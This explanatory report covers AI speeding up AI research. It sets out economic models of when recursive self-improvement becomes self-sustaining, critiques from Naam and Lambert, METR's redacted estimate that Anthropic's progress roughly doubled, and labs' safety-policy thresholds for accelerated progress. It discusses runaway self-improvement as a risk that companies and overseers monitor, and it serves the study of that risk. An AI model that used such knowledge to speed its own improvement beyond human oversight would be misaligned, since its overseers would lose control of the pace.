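| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities can also change how people spend their time |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people for the same work | Hiring depends on many other things |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises when a company pays for larger training runs |
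| Results of people, AI, and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Such experiments are expensive, and the choice of tasks matters |
| Defects in AI-written work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it | Whether human checking is keeping up | Companies may define defects differently |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether research is producing more efficient models | It doesn't show who or what found the improvement |

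The first of these would have helped Kwa, who had to guess how much time Anthropic's researchers spend on coding. If AI has reduced that time, code and other work are probably complements, and the lower estimates of uplift are better.

Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily report their number of researchers and how they split their spending, but tracking defects requires a system for labelling AI-written work and following it after release. They suggest that companies report sensitive information, such as how far AI influences major decisions, confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

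Anthropic's September release also covers how the company divides its computing power and the oversight of AI agents, about 30,000 of which were doing research and engineering in August. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures and will publish them regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). OpenAI has released similar data, including how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company measures how well its staff understand AI's work or has said what level of automation would lead it to impose limits.

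### From automation to faster progress

AI can speed up AI research only if it does some of the work, so tracking how much it has done over time helps show which changes in the trends it could have caused. Anthropic's code output per engineer was flat through 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code before February 2025. AI-written code at Anthropic therefore can't explain why time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024. It could have contributed to faster progress in 2026, when Claude was writing most of the code and had begun to lead some of the research.

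Automating one part of a job can leave the rest as slow as before, so a high share of AI-written code does not by itself show that progress sped up. A hypothetical project might take 50 hours of coding, 10 of review and 40 of other work without AI. If Claude cuts the coding to two hours of human time, but reviewing its much larger output takes 28, the project takes 70 hours instead of 100. That makes it about 1.4 times as fast, even though Claude writes nearly all the code. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

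Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held constant, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would multiply it by 2.1. In April, however, the company said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. If the formula is about right, the staff overestimated their uplift, as Anthropic suspected.

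The company's assessment has since moved closer to a doubling of research speed. In its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November it was warning in the listing document that future models could soon bring what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

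The automated share doesn't show whether that has happened, because it could rise from 26% to 50% while models improved at the same rate as before. Detecting a steeper trend requires measurements of successive models. METR used such measurements to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). These measurements take time to collect, and Europa Press reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the company may not recognize a significant acceleration until after it has occurred.

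## Economic models of when self-improvement sustains itself

Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the pace may not keep rising. Better AI can do more research, but research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats these as opposing forces. Economists have worked out how strong the first must be to outweigh the second, and have tried to measure whether it is that strong.

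### The simplest model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given number of chips. In the simplest model, it grows at this rate:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^*m* × *A*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is research labour and *m* is the return to labour. If *m* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the rate of progress for the same number of researchers.

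If AI can do everything the researchers do, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*m* − *b*). The growth rate rises as the software improves if *m*/*b* is above 1, and falls if *m*/*b* is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *m*) times as long as the last. The table shows two cases with *b* = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

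| Doubling | Time if *m* = 1.4 | Time if *m* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.1 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1 month | 6.5 years |

When *m* is 1.4, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into about 50 months. When *m* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone isn't enough for the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

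The ratio *m*/*b* determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between *m* and *b* determines how quickly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) caps *m* at 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The ratio can still be 1.4, for example with *m* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, but each doubling would then take 0.87 times as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration.

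Past progress by human researchers can be used to estimate the ratio *m*/*b*. If software has improved at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. For software quality to triple each year, labour must also triple each year if the ratio is 1, and must grow ninefold if the ratio is one half. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 review by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that the ratio could be above 1 but the evidence was mixed.

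### Adding chips

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Whether extra AI labour helps without extra chips depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Labour can replace chips if better planning means fewer or smaller experiments, but not if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute.

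The next table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't. It uses the standard formula, with equal weights on labour and compute.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and software can still improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips if *m*/*b* exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. A weight of one half reduces a ratio of 1.4 to an effective ratio of 0.7, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved.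 Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by buying many more chips per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. In the baseline model, σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

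The second model counts experiments near the scale of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. Compute got much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. A million automated researchers would then achieve no more than the existing staff unless they could run more large experiments.

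Both models use the same 27 observations, so their estimates differ only because they represent an experiment differently. Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant throughout the data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

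A shortage of chips might also matter less than the second model implies, for two reasons. AI might be better than people at predicting from small experiments how a method will work at full scale. If a test at a thousandth of the scale were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they had more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI would have reason to look for methods that work well on smaller runs.

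### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, develops the simple model in stages. Two of the economists explain in a note for METR that the group avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. The paper instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

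The first model includes only human researchers and the existing stock of algorithms, as in economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. The second adds AI capability as a separate quantity. Better algorithms and more training compute raise capability, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

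Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.3%. The improvement also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.2%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If the effect of capability on discovery rises to 1.6%, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. The loop can therefore cross the threshold of 1 without any visible jump in AI's abilities.

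The third model adds bottlenecks. AI may need people for parts of research it does badly, such as judging which ideas are worth trying. It may also run short of good training data or of chips to run experiments and AI researchers. Each bottleneck weakens the link from capability to discovery, so a loop that starts above the threshold can later fall below it.

Another version shows how such a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process AI can improve and half on one it can't. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for the first process to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stop. AI might also improve mainly at easily checked tasks, such as optimizing code. Algorithms could then improve ever faster without a similar acceleration in AI's economic usefulness.

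In the last stage, more capable AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop couldn't do so alone, and it would relieve a shortage of chips. But it is hard to measure, because much of the money that AI companies spend has come from investors rather than customers, and because estimating it requires five more elasticities.

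### The fifteen per cent threshold

To compare the research loop with data, the economists rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the return to research, *m*/*b* in the simplest model, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. On these assumptions, self-improvement sustains itself only if a rise of one ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from the first to the second raised its research productivity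 by 15%.

The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it was for Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

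The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in the threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether they include improvements made after pretraining. If algorithms improve 2.1-fold while research effort triples, the threshold rises to 23%. If they improve tenfold, it falls to 7%, and 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The growth rate of research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

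The gain per point could also have risen recently, even if it averaged 9%. If uplift rose from one to two over the first 12 points and from two to four over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point, above the threshold. The economists think the gain per point is probably rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

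AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing a few figures. The economists most want to know how fast algorithms have improved inside the companies since 2024, and how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public data exist on that last category. The economists also want direct measures of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances.

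The ideal way to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other would be an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

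The technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam thinks the research loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he uses the same economic model to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The table uses the economists' calibration to show how much uplift since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that range implies. The gain per point is the natural logarithm of the uplift, divided by 16.

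| Gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | Increase needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6% | 9-fold |
| 1.6 times | 2.9% | 5-fold |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 3.6-fold |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 1.8-fold |
| 12 times | 15.5% | none |

On this calibration, Naam's range corresponds to research that is about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive as it was without AI. This range isn't directly comparable to the fourfold uplift that staff reported, because uplift translates only partly into faster research. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, a fourfold uplift roughly doubles the pace of research when compute is fixed, which leaves the loop about 3 times too weak. A twofold uplift makes research 1.5 times as productive and leaves the loop 6.5 times too weak. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable if the true uplift is around two, but it depends on the same uncertain threshold.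 If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a twofold uplift leaves the loop only about 3 times too weak.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's supporting arguments. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of real research, that each improvement in AI speeds research up by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating.

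METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed weakens the last of these. Salvaggio reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Smith notes that even Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, economists who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, find that progress has sped up. They argue that each unit of progress has also become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

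Faster progress doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because a loop below the threshold can also speed up progress. In the simplest model with *m* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, an innovation that suddenly quadruples research labour makes *A* grow 2.6 times as fast, which at first would look much like the start of an explosion. If labour then grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate falls by about a fifth with each doubling of *A* and returns to its original level between the fourth and fifth doublings.

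*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a separate model, and adds that a loop just past the threshold may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. Determining whether a loop is above the threshold requires data on how much each generation of AI adds to research productivity and how much harder further progress has become.

Burtsev's model also suggests that studying a single company could lead researchers to underestimate the loop's strength. Suppose two companies each have a loop of strength 0.7, too weak to sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, new hires or shared tools, their combined loop has a strength of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

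Naam's claim about short tasks has held up better. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal data show that the length of task its AI can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. The best reply is from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits AI for the same reasons mathematics does: researchers can check results, models can practice thousands of times, and it helps to be persistent and to connect ideas from different fields. If he is right, current task lengths are weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do whole projects.

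The analogy is weaker where experiments are slow. A model can check a proof in minutes, but it may take an expensive training run to find out whether an idea improves the largest models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also accepts that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Lossy self-improvement

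In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but expects losses in the process to prevent a runaway acceleration. Lambert argues that the usual account of RSI assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is larger than the last, and that the loop runs without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, so that in retrospect progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential.

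One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers have to make many methods work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in training a model after pretraining is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. Company politics are another source, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

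Lambert's main objection is to the idea that thousands of agents could produce thousands of times as much progress. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. The agents also tend to propose similar solutions. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, shows how quickly such gains run out. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* agents, then:

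speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*n*)

If agents can divide 90% of the work among themselves, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand finish it just under ten times as fast. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly sceptical of very large groups of agents.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per attempt. They appeared to have found the easy improvements but not the harder ones.

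However, Amdahl's law assumes that the undivided 10% of the work never gets faster. More capable models might plan experiments and choose among results faster than people can. If AI also did that 10% ten times as fast, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. The NanoGPT study likewise shows where one generation of agents ran out of ideas, but a self-improvement loop would replace those agents with better ones.

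Losing some of the productivity gain during development also doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. In Burtsev's model, the strength of the loop is the potential gain in research productivity, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives development and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If slow reviews, failed experiments and internal politics eliminate half the gain, the loop can still sustain itself as long as the potential gain is more than twice the rate at which research gets harder. People can remain involved, provided they evaluate and use AI's work efficiently. To show that friction prevents a takeoff, Lambert would need to show that the losses are large enough to bring the loop below the threshold for sustaining itself.

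METR's later finding of a faster pace is weaker evidence against Lambert's view than against Naam's, because Lambert had already predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step as companies used AI to make the most obvious improvements to their research. The disagreement is about what happens after those improvements run out, which one fast year can't settle. Lambert also thinks that lossy self-improvement could produce AGI in the common sense of a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. AGI would then arrive without the runaway acceleration that many people expect from RSI.

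## METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

Whether AI has already sped up research at one company is easier to check than whether a speed-up will sustain itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more capable, and the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

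This is an operational definition of roughly what Jack Clark called prosaic RSI. The first condition concerns the rate of progress, and the second concerns what causes that rate. Neither requires AI to work without people, and a company could meet both even if progress then stopped accelerating.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two self-improvement levels. A model reaches the lower level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared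 with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Doubling the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's first condition but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold criterion. It might meet DeepMind's first threshold, depending on what counts as substantial.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did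 not try the unreleased models or ask to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares that judgement with METR's calculations from benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
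| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

### The evidence for a steeper slope

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, it dated each by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

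The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Different assumptions give values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis identified the same problem in Epoch's index, since the ratio of two slopes depends on how the scale stretches different ranges of ability.

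METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers' models. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist of tasks with clear answers, so the pace of progress may have doubled on them without doubling in open-ended work.

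METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. METR acknowledges that an unusually slow earlier period could have exaggerated the acceleration. The acceleration could also be understated, because Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code for much of 2025, and any help from it would have raised the baseline.

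### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times the old pace, and AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times, slightly short of a doubling. The shortfall may not matter for Anthropic's threshold, because according to Cotra's summary of the policy, the doubling only has to be plausibly attributable to AI.

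The public evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence for the slope. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

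With training compute ruled out, the compute a company uses for experiments could still explain some of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Greenblatt's formula has exponents of 0.55 for uplift and 0.45 for compute, so doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold uplift if research compute stays fixed, but a twofold uplift if research compute also doubles. In the second case, AI would account for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

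Tadepalli assumes this increase in research compute, because Anthropic has not published the figures that would show it. Even if the increase happened, how much of the faster progress to attribute to AI depends on why it happened. If Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because Claude was producing more experiments worth running, AI indirectly caused the increase in compute too. If Anthropic would have done so anyway, the added compute is a separate cause of the faster progress. Anthropic's second condition contrasts automation with growth in compute, so it doesn't clearly cover a case in which automation leads to that growth.

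### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

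According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore check whether the published AECI scores support a slope of 1.9, but not whether the other evidence supports an overall judgement of two. The 80% figure is even harder to check because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. dprkay quotes a researcher who favoured a rival explanation, which appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

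The redacted evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic released it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to make faster progress.

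### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold. Cotra also argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress.

The first step is to separate algorithms from training compute. Capability depends on effective compute, the product of the two, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute had originally contributed one unit out of three, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5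 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that AI doesn't change the supply of compute:

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the range of 4 to 9. The following results come from changing only the exponent on labour and assigning the remainder to compute.

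| Exponent on labour | Researcher speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | If they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

If research depends mostly on experiments, researchers would have to speed up by an implausibly large amount to double the pace of progress. It would then be more natural to conclude that something other than labour had also changed. The result also depends on how much faster algorithms must improve to double the overall pace. Industry estimates are that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.1-fold. On those figures, algorithms would have to improve 3.9 times as fast, and with equal exponents researchers would have to work 15 times as fast. Those estimates may not fit Anthropic, but they show that Cotra's range is not an upper limit.

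The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so its researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, without claiming much precision.

The adjustment could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that research staff and experiment compute each had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. At 2.5 times that rate, three months would use up as many ideas as seven and a half months did before. If staff and compute grew no faster than before, researchers would have to work 6.25 times as fast at the start, about 10.5 times as fast after three months, and nearly 18 times as fast after six.

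Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring more people, however many. In October, Anthropic's staff reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which is surprisingly close to the calculation.

The match is weak evidence, however. The 12 comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as a very loose estimate. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In METR's survey earlier in the year, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the measure. A staff poll about speed could therefore produce a 12 even if the uplift that matters for Cotra's calculation were much smaller.

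The calculation also assumes that AI doubled the pace of progress and works out how much more productive researchers would have to be, so it can't show that AI caused the doubling. If the required increase seems too high to believe, that is a reason to doubt METR's estimate, the share of the acceleration attributed to AI, or the formula.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on the strength of the whole research loop, which METR's ratio doesn't measure. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described only "signs of life" that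 it might do so soon.

### A lasting change or a single jump

The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, tried two dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4-point rate covers only the two months before Mythos Preview, so one unusually strong model has a large effect on it.

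A single jump in scores can also look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, but every model from the middle of the year onwards gets six extra points because the company has started training larger models. A line fitted through seven evenly spaced models would rise by about 23 points a year, 1.5 times the true rate. Later models make the difference clear, because after a single jump their scores go back to rising by 15 points a year.

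Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased internal models matter because they extend the series beyond that jump, and their measured capability continues to rise quickly. dprkay agrees that they rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The factor rises to 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to allow time for the model to affect research. On this account, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's central estimate, at least for much of 2026.

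The estimate relies on unreleased models. Nobody outside Anthropic can retest them, and the company could decline individual requests for data, so readers can't check whether the models on the graph are a representative selection. They also may not be fully separate observations, since dprkay suspects that two of them are different versions of public models with the same pretraining, because their dates match.

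Another objection is that the estimate covers only one laboratory, and a different one may have accelerated in the same way earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the break in Epoch's index that year was an acceleration at OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their trend became about twice as steep. That change is visible in public models on Epoch's ordinary index. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

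METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it also gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. The two explanations differ on what has kept the slope steep since then. One test would be to look for a second acceleration at OpenAI, which got its gain from reasoning models in 2024 and whose researchers also have strong coding agents. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but recovery from two poor years of pretraining could explain that.

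Measurements from outside the companies would avoid the problems with redaction and unreleased models. In a note of 14 August, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records would show useful work that a benchmark might miss. But an increase in mathematics or cybersecurity discoveries wouldn't show that AI companies were improving their models faster, because it could come from many more people using the same models. The algorithms data are more relevant to the pace of model improvement.

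### The share sale and the August risk report

Anthropic invited METR to review its data while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company planned the sale for later in November and that it could be the largest ever. A company about to sell shares could benefit from an outside report that its technology is advancing twice as fast as before.

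METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data. It had sole control over its methods and conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

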